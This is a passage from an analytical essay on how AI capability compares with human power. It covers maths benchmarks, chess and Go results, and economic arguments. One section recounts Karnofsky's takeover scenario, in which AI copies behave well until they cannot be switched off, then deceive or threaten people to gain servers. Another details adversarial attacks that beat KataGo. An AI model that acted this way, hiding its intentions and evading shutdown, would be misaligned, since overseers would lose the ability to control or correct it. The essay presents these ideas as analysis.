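| POWER, if both have the same opportunities | 0.75 | 0.75 | Equal |
| POWER with each agent's own skill | 0.63 | 0.56 | A |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure, with ζ = 2 | 0.70 bits | −0.42 bits | A |
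| Robustness | – | – | Depends on what can go wrong |

Only A can give outcome 1 a 90% chance, and only B can give outcome 3 a 50% chance, so neither option set contains the other. This stays true however we relabel the outcomes. B's set can't contain A's because none of B's lotteries gives any outcome more than a 50% chance, and A's can't contain B's because all of B's lotteries give every outcome some chance and none of A's do. B would dominate A if we counted only which outcomes each can bring about at all, since B has the wider range.

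The POWER figures assume that rewards for the three outcomes are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If A and B operate the same control panel, and a perfect operator could use it to bring about any of the three outcomes with certainty, both have a POWER of 0.75. Only Turner's repaired version reflects that A is the better operator.

Tarsney's relations don't rank the two agents, but a random agent would prefer A's options at least two-thirds of the time. It does better with A's options whenever outcome 3 is not its favourite, and each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. Tarsney notes that one can define looser relations than his four that still predict such choices. Those relations would rank this pair, though no relation could rank every pair like Veto and Boost.

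In Heitzig and Potham's formula, which agent scores higher depends on the exponent. With an exponent of zero, every reachable goal would count as 1 however unlikely it was, so the formula would measure only range and B would win by three to two. B stays ahead until the exponent reaches about 0.69. Heitzig and Potham require an exponent above 1, which puts A ahead. But even with an exponent of 2, B overtakes A if we divide outcome 3 into five separate goals, each of which B can reach with probability 0.5.

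Which agent is more robust depends on what can go wrong. Suppose the outcomes are arrivals at three hospitals, and a patient needs to reach any open one. When all three are open, A and B always succeed. If a flood closes hospital 1, A can aim for hospital 2 and succeed 90% of the time. B succeeds only 75% of the time, because when it aims for hospital 2 it gets there 50% of the time and ends up at hospital 3 another 25%. But if a flood closes hospitals 1 and 2, A can't reach an open hospital, while B still has a 50% chance of reaching hospital 3. If these are the only two kinds of flood, B is more likely to succeed overall when the second kind is more than 0.3 times as common as the first.

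### When reliability becomes range

Suppose B practises until it can give any of the three outcomes a 90% chance, with 5% left for each of the others. B can bring about no new outcomes, because it could already bring about all three. But its new option set extends beyond its old one in every direction, so by Tarsney's strongest relation B has gained power, regardless of what it wants.

Effectiveness therefore counts as part of range when an option set is made of probabilities. After practising, B can bring about outcome 1 with a 90% chance, which B couldn't do before. Efficiency also matters if there is a deadline. If an AI makes the same choices as a person but thinks a thousand times as fast, the two have the same option set when neither has a deadline, but the AI's is probably larger when both have only a minute.

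So an AI with a larger option set than a person may only be better at things the person can already do. To find out whether it can do anything new, we have to check whether it has a real chance of bringing about an outcome that the person never could. The answer also depends on how high a chance we require, as it does with repeated attempts at a test problem. If we require 50%, B before its practice can do three things and A can do two. If we require 60%, A can still do two and B can do nothing.

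## What AI systems do faster than people, and what they do first

Most comparisons between AI systems and people use tasks that people can already do. These comparisons can show that an AI is faster, cheaper or more reliable than people, but not that it can do things people can't. Open mathematical problems are better evidence of that, because an AI that solves one has done something nobody had done before. AI systems solved many such problems in 2026, though people might have been able to solve them too.

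### Comparisons at equal time

In November 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks, one of which is to make a piece of code run faster. METR gave the tasks to 61 human experts and to AI agents. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, divided among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

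The agents did well early on because they could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as a person. People gained more from extra hours, so which group did better depended on how much time they were given. One agent wrote code for a graphics processor that ran faster than any of the experts' code, but that doesn't show people could never write code that runs as fast.

Those models are now two years old, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a more recent comparison. Anthropic asks a model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, while one of Anthropic's models made it about 52 times as fast. If the original code took 52 minutes to run, the person's version would take 13 minutes and the model's would take about one.

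This doesn't show what a person could achieve with more time. If a person takes four to eight hours to make code four times as fast, each doubling of speed takes two to four hours. A 52-fold gain is about 5.7 doublings, which would take 11 to 23 hours at the same rate. But later doublings are usually harder, and a person might never get that far. The size of the speedup also depends on how inefficient the original code is. If one mistake makes the code ten times slower, fixing it is enough for a tenfold gain.

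### METR's time horizon

METR also measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% *time horizon* as the task length at which an AI should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR works it out from more than a hundred software tasks:

1. People attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours (√(2 × 8)).
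2. The AI attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task.
3. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

According to emptysqua.re's blog post about the method, *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, the horizon grew quickly, from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, because the model was close to the limit of what the existing tasks can measure. A 16-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 hours, though the model may finish them much sooner.

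A task that nobody completes has no successful times to average, so it can't be placed on this scale. If one AI could do every task on METR's list, and another could do all of those and ten more that no person could ever do, both would get the same time horizon. METR could estimate how long a person would take on a task that nobody has finished, but only by assuming that a person would eventually finish it. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have the same limitation.

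The method does show that experts differ in what they can do before a deadline. Some of METR's participants gave up, got the wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, and their attempts don't count towards a task's length. If two out of five experts finish a task, one in three hours and the other in five, its length is about 3.9 hours. An AI that completes it has done something that only two of the five experts managed.

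### How many open problems $300 can solve

Tests made of unsolved problems avoid this limitation. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published one based on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about these problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that were still open. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that he chose those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and that a person who solved any of them could expect to publish the result in a leading journal.

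In one test, an AI must prove or disprove 68 conjectures in *Lean*, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while four other leading models solved none.

Astra also solved a third conjecture in the same run, but Epoch didn't count it because the solution cost $405. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch used an older model's rates, which were about half as high. Astra could therefore spend more than $500 per conjecture at its real prices. Epoch also let Astra make further attempts outside the official test, some with larger budgets.

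| Budget | Conjectures solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, $200 each | 0 |
| One attempt, $230 each | 1 |
| One attempt, $300 each (the official score) | 2 |
| One attempt, $500 each | 3 |
| Several attempts, over $220,000 in total | 5 |

The first four rows come from the official run and assume that Astra would have worked the same way under each limit. It might not have, since it could see how much money it supposedly had left.

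The cost also varied between attempts. Astra disproved conjecture 74 in all six of its attempts, for between $47 and $271. A $100 limit would have allowed only two of those six solutions, and a $200 limit four. Astra solved two other conjectures in only one of three attempts each.

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the conjectures it never solved. As with pass@k, about three failures per conjecture are only weak evidence that it can't solve them. It might also find a proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to an earlier Erdős problem. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a difficult known result that the written proof could cite.

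According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the number of conjectures solved, with or without AI, had risen to 17 by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a large set of results that OpenAI released that month. So two months after the test began, at least a quarter of the conjectures had turned out to be solvable, although Astra's official score was only 3%.

### Who has checked the Navier–Stokes proof

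The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for showing whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that a flow can blow up, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

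Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that OpenAI used around 10,000 AI agents at a time. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and that Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person about 440 years of full-time work. Willison estimates that the whole project, including every problem OpenAI tried, would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounted for a little over two-fifths of the output, or about $6.5 million.

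The Lean version passes the computer's checks. But Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the exact statement in the code, so people still have to check that this statement matches the real problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed in October that the Lean proof doesn't match OpenAI's written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its agents may have found two different proofs.

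The proof also relies on an outside force that stirs the fluid, which Clay's rules allow, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but that it would take its time over the review. A solution can win the prize only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI says it won't claim the money.

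On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a paper claiming that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. They had not yet released a data file that others need to check a key step. The two had been working on related equations with AI's help before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished drafts, and OpenAI denies that it did.

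### Who has checked the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group of results solved one problem, the model succeeded on about 9%. The true rate could be higher, because one group may cover several problems, or lower, because some results are only partial solutions.

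Checking is far from complete. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs at the end of November. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, because a wrong sign in one also affected the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on how to release the work but has not endorsed the results.

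Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, though he thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without that information, nobody can tell which kinds of problem the model cannot solve.

### Broad search or new ideas

Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, has considerably changed his assessment of AI. In October 2025, a senior OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Tao then considered AI most useful for saving time on tedious work such as searching the literature. A year later, in his lecture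 slides *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) wrote that mathematics was entering an era of "proof abundance". He added that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing.

Tao thinks mathematics suits AI because computers can check proofs, nobody has to run physical experiments, and models can learn from an enormous literature. These conditions would help a system that works mainly by broad search, but they don't rule out new ideas, because a system that has a good idea also needs some way to recognise it.

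Bloom, who has studied many of the AI solutions to Erdős problems, divides them into two groups. Many used simple variations on well-known techniques to solve obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten. But three, which he calls a watershed, solved famous problems on which people had published many papers. One of these disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. But he and Adamczewski warn that a famous problem can have a simple solution that everyone missed, and that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from a new combination of old ones.

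AI systems could get many results first by trying new combinations of known problems and techniques. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems and 1,000 known techniques, which makes a million pairs to try. A mathematician who tries one pair a week would need about 19,000 years. Ten thousand AI agents that each spend three hours on a pair would finish in less than two weeks. A person could have tried any one of these pairs, and 10,000 mathematicians could try them all in about two years, but no such group would agree to spend its time that way.

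The physicist Edward Witten makes a similar point about another of OpenAI's results. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". On this view, mathematicians were able to do the work but had too few people to do it.

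Other results are better evidence of new ideas. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, others had used related techniques to solve more problems. Astra solved conjecture 74 six times, using what seem to be three different arguments, so its success didn't depend on one lucky discovery. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that a certain kind of network exists, and Astra proved that it doesn't. People who expect a conjecture to be true may spend little time trying to disprove it, but an AI can easily try both.

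In other cases, people and AI both contributed ideas. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied some of the key steps.

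### Unsolved or unsolvable

None of these solutions shows that people could never have solved the problem themselves. Mathematicians were already close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Martin Hairer, who works in the field, told NPR that everyone had expected it to be the next Millennium Prize Problem solved. Astra's argument about conjecture 74 is elementary, and the problem had stayed open for decades only because nobody had found it.

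The choice of problems also limits what the results can show. People wrote all 68 conjectures in Epoch's test, so they understood the questions, even if they couldn't answer them. An AI with a wider range of thought than people might also ask questions that would never occur to a person. Some mathematicians suspect that the model behind the 722 manuscripts chose some of its own problems, because those problems were so specialised or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this.

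Another test is whether people can follow an AI's solution once they have it. People have followed at least one of Astra's proofs, which is about sets of whole numbers in which every choice of members has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. In 1931, Erdős began to wonder how small the largest member could be. With *n* numbers, doubling gives a largest member of 2ⁿ⁻¹, and he believed that the largest member could never be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like if *n* is large enough. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this version more natural.

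The Navier–Stokes proof is much harder to follow. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans", though he thinks it could be useful after serious rewriting. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes an expert who found one of the 722 manuscripts, a solution to one of his favourite problems, unintelligible. But bad writing doesn't show that an idea is beyond people, and mathematicians have often needed years to simplify each other's proofs.

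The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more serious test. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library have certified that the statement and the proof are correct, but nobody has read the whole proof. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He admits he doesn't yet fully understand the parts Claude worked out.

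Someone who read 20 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 50 years to finish a 250,000-page proof. Fifty people could read it in one year, but each would have read only 2% of the argument. If mathematicians later find a short explanation, then the proof was hard only because of its length and presentation. If no short explanation exists, people could check every step and know that the result is true without ever understanding why. A mind with a much larger memory might be able to understand it.

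## Power against opponents, with tools and institutions

An AI that is good at proving theorems may not be good at getting its way against people. Opponents such as a rival company, an army or a chess player respond to what the AI does and can make its task harder, whereas a conjecture doesn't get harder when somebody tries to prove it.

Political theorists distinguish *power to*, the ability to bring something about, from *power over*, the ability to control or harm somebody else. Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), treats power as an ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not they affect anyone else. Steven Lukes is mainly concerned with power over people. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he holds that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. A can do this by winning an open argument, by keeping an issue off the agenda,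 or by shaping what B wants so that B never objects. In the second edition (2005), Lukes accepted that people can have power without using it, and that power over others is only one kind of power.

An AI could have a lot of power to do things but little power over people, or the reverse. Finding a cure that no researcher had found would not by itself give it control over anybody. A program that chooses the news for a billion readers might shape what they want, even though a human editor could do the same work for one reader. Tarsney's inclusion relation doesn't measure power over others, so it can't show who would win if two agents wanted incompatible things.

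### When an opponent sets the deadline

Suppose a company is certain to develop a drug in ten years if it has no competition, but a rival develops the same drug in nine and patents it. The company's scientists are as able as before, but the company has lost an option it would have had alone. The rival has gained power over the company without being able to do anything the company couldn't do.

The time hierarchy theorem assumes a time limit fixed in advance, but in a race, each side's speed sets the other's limit.

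Luck gives the slower side some chance of winning. Suppose each side's chance of making a discovery stays the same from day to day, and one side is *k* times as fast on average. The slower side then makes the discovery first with probability 1/(*k* + 1). It wins about 9% of races against a rival ten times as fast, and about 0.1% against one a thousand times as fast. When luck matters less, as in the drug example, even a small difference in speed can decide every race.

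Speed has this effect only when one side's success prevents the other's. A student who learns algebra quickly, for example, doesn't stop a slower classmate from learning it. Even in a contest, the slower side can win if it starts early enough or has more resources.

### Chess with a missing piece

In chess, the stronger player can start without one of their pieces, which makes it possible to measure how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. The best programs have been far stronger than any person for about two decades. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free program, have trained versions of it specifically for games with this kind of handicap.

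Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions on his home computers, describes three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Nakamura drew a very fast match in which the program played without its queen. He lost by 14 points to 2 when it played without a knight, and by 9.5 to 4.5 when it played without a rook. (A win is worth one point and a draw half a point.) In the rook match, each side had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move, and Nakamura had the small advantage of moving first in eight of the 14 games.

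Other strong players have had similar trouble. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers fast and slow games in which the program played without a rook. Its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which the program gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight.

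| Handicap | Opponents | Time for the human | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Members of the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen for knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 points to Xiong's 20 |

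Kaufman estimates that at the start of a game a knight is worth about three pawns, a rook four and a queen eight. By that estimate, Xiong began each game of the contest he won about five pawns ahead. Kaufman had offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters and nine international masters (the rank below grandmaster) tried at the time limit Xiong used, and only he succeeded. He lost more games than he won on his first day. He thought that his earlier practice against another of the handicap versions had helped.

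The results in Jerusalem look similar to those against the top 50, but the opponents were much weaker, with an average rating of 2166 compared with 2714. Kaufman calculates that the program performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games against the top 50 and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The difference is almost 600 points, and a player rated 600 points above an opponent should score about 97%. In a 60-move game, the slow limit gives a person two hours instead of five minutes. Only the humans benefited from the extra time, because the program moved quickly at both limits and played up to 12 games at once in Jerusalem.

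This comparison isn't exact, because the two groups differed and many of the Jerusalem players were young and probably better than their ratings. But other results also suggest that time matters. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), another grandmaster with an extra knight lost six games and drew four when he had three minutes a game plus two seconds a move. He won one and drew three of his other four games.

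Much, but not all, of the program's advantage is therefore efficiency. Even with 90 minutes, nobody in Jerusalem won with an extra rook unless an analysis program rated their play at least 97% accurate, and some players who scored above 90% lost. Kaufman estimates that, at this speed, the program would be evenly matched without a rook against an international master rated about 2400, and without a knight against a strong grandmaster rated about 2600.

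With perfect play, the person who has an extra rook should always win, so the program wins only because its opponents make mistakes. It makes mistakes more likely by keeping the position complicated and avoiding even exchanges of pieces, since, as Kaufman points out, having eight points' worth of pieces against nine is better than having four against five. The program's power over a player therefore depends on the player's weaknesses, and it also depends on what the player wants. In the contest for $300, people could fairly easily draw by repeating moves, but draws alone couldn't win them the prize.

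Skill also cannot replace every resource. A chess player with only a king left cannot checkmate anyone, however well they play. An AI with no money, no access to computers and nobody willing to help it might be in a similar position.

### How people beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, people have beaten a program far stronger than any professional, even while giving it a large head start. Players take turns placing stones on a board and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. The program, KataGo, was the strongest freely available Go program in 2022 and had become superhuman by playing an enormous number of games against itself.

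Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, where KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

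Even amateurs can beat the attacking program. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often did not drop until one move before KataGo lost the whole ring.

A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from records of these games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He even won after giving it a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would beat almost anyone.

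These results mean we can't always rank players by their power over each other. KataGo beats professionals, the attacking program beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacking program. The results also show that a player can win on average without being dominant. KataGo is better than people in almost every position, but a beginner can learn to see a danger that it misses. By Arbital's definition, KataGo isn't "efficient" relative to people, because they can predict one of its mistakes.

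KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with rings to its training. The original attack soon stopped working, but a retrained version won 47% of games against the improved KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences against new attackers.

| Defence | How often a new attacker won |
|---|---|
| More training on positions with rings | 56%, when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move |
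| Nine rounds of training an attacker and a defender in turn | 81%, when the defender examined 512 positions per move |
| A different kind of neural network, trained from scratch | 78%, when the program examined 65,536 positions per move |

The defences did help. The attacker that won 81% of its games against the second defence won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions, although another attacker won 42% even when the defender examined 65,536. Defending against an unchanging attack took few resources, but each system remained vulnerable to small variations on the ring that a person would find no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a group that looked dead comes back to life. A human expert successfully carried out some of the new attacks.

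People might not do so well against other AI systems. KataGo had been public for years before anyone is known to have used this weakness, and finding it took another AI and a lot of computing. The versions of KataGo in these tests also didn't learn between games, whereas a person who lost a ring of stones would watch for rings in the next game. Each trick might work only once against an AI that learned from its defeats, though one success may be enough in some contests, such as a war.

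### Winning by numbers

An AI might not need to be better than people at anything to overpower them, if there were enough copies of it. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines AI systems that can do about what a remote worker can, and asks whether they could overpower humanity if they all tried to.

Karnofsky's argument relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ steps and each copy runs at 10¹⁴ steps per second. A copy then uses about 3 × 10²¹ steps in a year, so the computers that trained the AI could instead run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's estimate is several hundred million, which is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

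The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power. If there were 300 million of them, four doublings would bring their number to almost 5 billion.

Karnofsky expects that the AIs would behave well until they had somewhere to run where people couldn't switch them off. They might persuade or threaten people into renting servers for them, or deceive a company into thinking they were doing its work. He doubts that the AIs' lack of bodies would protect us, because we would have reason to worry if hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet were using the internet to bring down our civilisation. He also doesn't expect warning signs to be enough, because revolutions can go from scattered incidents to open fighting very quickly.

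The most important premise is that the AIs would coordinate against people. Karnofsky assumes this for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons for other posts. He argues that AIs belonging to different companies and governments won't keep each other in check if they have more in common with each other than with us. But if half of them stayed loyal, people would have as many AIs on their side as against them, plus nearly all the world's land, factories and weapons.

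Karnofsky's AIs would be nearly identical, like the members of Bostrom's copy clan, so they could cooperate easily, but they would also share the same weaknesses. The ring strategy works against every copy of KataGo, and if people found a similar flaw in one of these AIs, they could use it against hundreds of millions of them.

### Power that depends on other people

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that intelligence is what makes people powerful. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas. Somebody then asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel realised that his definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

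Patel concludes that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, so officials and soldiers carry out its orders. Patel thinks skill at valuable tasks such as coding has little to do with power, and he notes that "the physicists are not running the world." AI developers mostly train their systems for this kind of skill.

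Legg and Hutter's formal definition avoids the problem with Stalin because it uses the same set of environments for every agent, so no agent starts with an advantage like a secret police force. Patel's informal version mixes an agent's ability with its position.

Patel thinks that intelligence makes groups powerful. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, without any single AI outthinking humanity.

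A reader replied that human power depends on social position because no one person has every skill. A great physicist may be bad at politics, and a president may not know what physics makes possible. An AI could understand both, and thousands of copies could pursue the same plan without winning each other's trust, which would remove much of the need for authority within the group. The copies would still need people's cooperation for whatever machines couldn't do, so how long legitimacy protects us depends partly on how much work people still do.

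### Losing influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI tried to take it. Governments, companies and cultures now serve human interests partly because they can't function without people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to offer people something in return. If AI could do the same work more cheaply, they would have less reason to do so.

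A government that lives off oil revenue depends less on its citizens than one that taxes their wages, so it can more easily ignore what they want. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies might be in the same position. In this argument, humans could lose power without anyone making a hostile decision, because AI only has to be cheaper than people for competition to favour it. A company that kept its human staff might lose customers to one that didn't, and a country that protected its workers might fall behind its neighbours.

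One reply is that people would still have work because of *comparative advantage*. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Noah Smith, another economist, has applied the idea to AI. Suppose an AI and a person can each write contracts or translate documents.

| | Contracts per hour | Translated pages per hour |
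|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 20 |
| Person | 0.1 | 2 |

The AI is better at both writing contracts and translating, but in the six minutes it takes to translate two pages, it could write a whole contract. The person gives up only a tenth of a contract by translating the same pages. If the AI's time is limited, it makes sense for the AI to write contracts and for the person to translate.

The person's wage then depends on how scarce AI time is. If each contract sells for $20, an hour of the AI's time is worth $200. Each hour the person works saves six minutes of that time, so an employer could pay up to $20 an hour. But if anybody can rent another copy of the AI for $1 an hour, six minutes cost 10 cents, and no employer would pay the person more than 10 cents an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage but can no longer earn a living from it. The reply is convincing only if computing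 stays scarce relative to demand.

Even a good wage might not preserve people's influence. Workers have often won concessions because replacing them was difficult or expensive. If the translator earned $20 an hour and went on strike, the employer could get the same work done by buying six minutes of AI time for $20. People who owned AI systems would keep their income and influence, so the outcome would also depend on how many people owned the systems.

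### Capability without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI can become very capable without becoming very powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people can control how much an AI has. For example, a system that designs excellent investments but can't spend money without approval has little power over the market. Their proposals focus on such limits because they doubt anyone can stop AI from becoming more capable.

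Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with people who have no technology. Human bodies and brains have barely changed in thousands of years, but technology now lets people alter the planet's climate. Compared with people who lived before modern technology, we are already superintelligent in a sense. They see AI as another technology people can use to extend their abilities.

"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) warns against drawing conclusions from games. Chess rewards fast and accurate calculation, which people are particularly bad at, and the paper argues that few important tasks are like that. Some outcomes are also too uncertain for any forecaster to do much better than people already do. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, even a perfect forecaster will be right on only 60% of tosses, and so will a person who always guesses heads. The paper predicts that AI will not do much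 better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

A small advantage can matter a great deal if an agent can use it many times. Someone with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent, even-money bets has about a 98% chance of coming out ahead. An investor could therefore get rich from forecasts that were only slightly better than everyone else's.

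The claim that people can limit AI's power also assumes that they will choose to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes would be serious, as they have with earlier technologies. Their critics reply that the least cautious organisations matter most. In July 2025, after an update, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting violent abuse. The company briefly took it offline, and when it returned, people went on asking it factual questions. The case shows that a company can be careless with an AI that millions of people use and still keep its users. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because mistakes by a chatbot on a social network are less serious than mistakes by an AI running a power station.

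### Which humans to compare with AI

Many of these disagreements are partly about which humans to compare AI with, since the same AI can be more powerful than humans in one comparison and not in another. Karnofsky considers a population of AIs against humans whose own AIs have changed sides, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI themselves.

| Human side | Chess | Go | Politics and the economy |
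|---|---|---|---|
| One person without help | Loses, and in fast games may lose even with an extra rook | Loses | Has little chance against millions of copies |
| One person who has studied the AI's weaknesses | Does better, but still needs extra pieces | Can beat KataGo | Depends on whether the AI has such a weakness and can correct it |
| One person with an equally good program | About even | About even | Still heavily outnumbered |
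| A society whose own AI is as good and stays loyal | About even | About even | Probably ahead, since it starts with more resources |

In the last two rows, the AI does most of the work. A chess player with a program only needs to know the rules and copy its moves. This is why DragonGod left human-level AI out of the list of human tools, but using such an AI still gives a person practical power. If a general can reliably get an AI to plan a battle, the general has the power to win that battle, even without understanding the plan.

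But this holds only if the AI does what people want and they can tell whether it has. Checking takes time, which is a disadvantage against an opponent that doesn't check. Suppose an AI makes a decision in one second and a person takes 59 seconds to review it. Making the AI ten times as fast would shorten the process only from 60 seconds to 59.1. An opponent with an equally fast original AI who skips the review can make 60 decisions in a minute.

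A country or company that requires human review might therefore lose to one that doesn't, so both sides have a reason to give their AI more freedom, even if neither wants to. They could avoid this by agreeing to the same limits and each checking that the other follows them.
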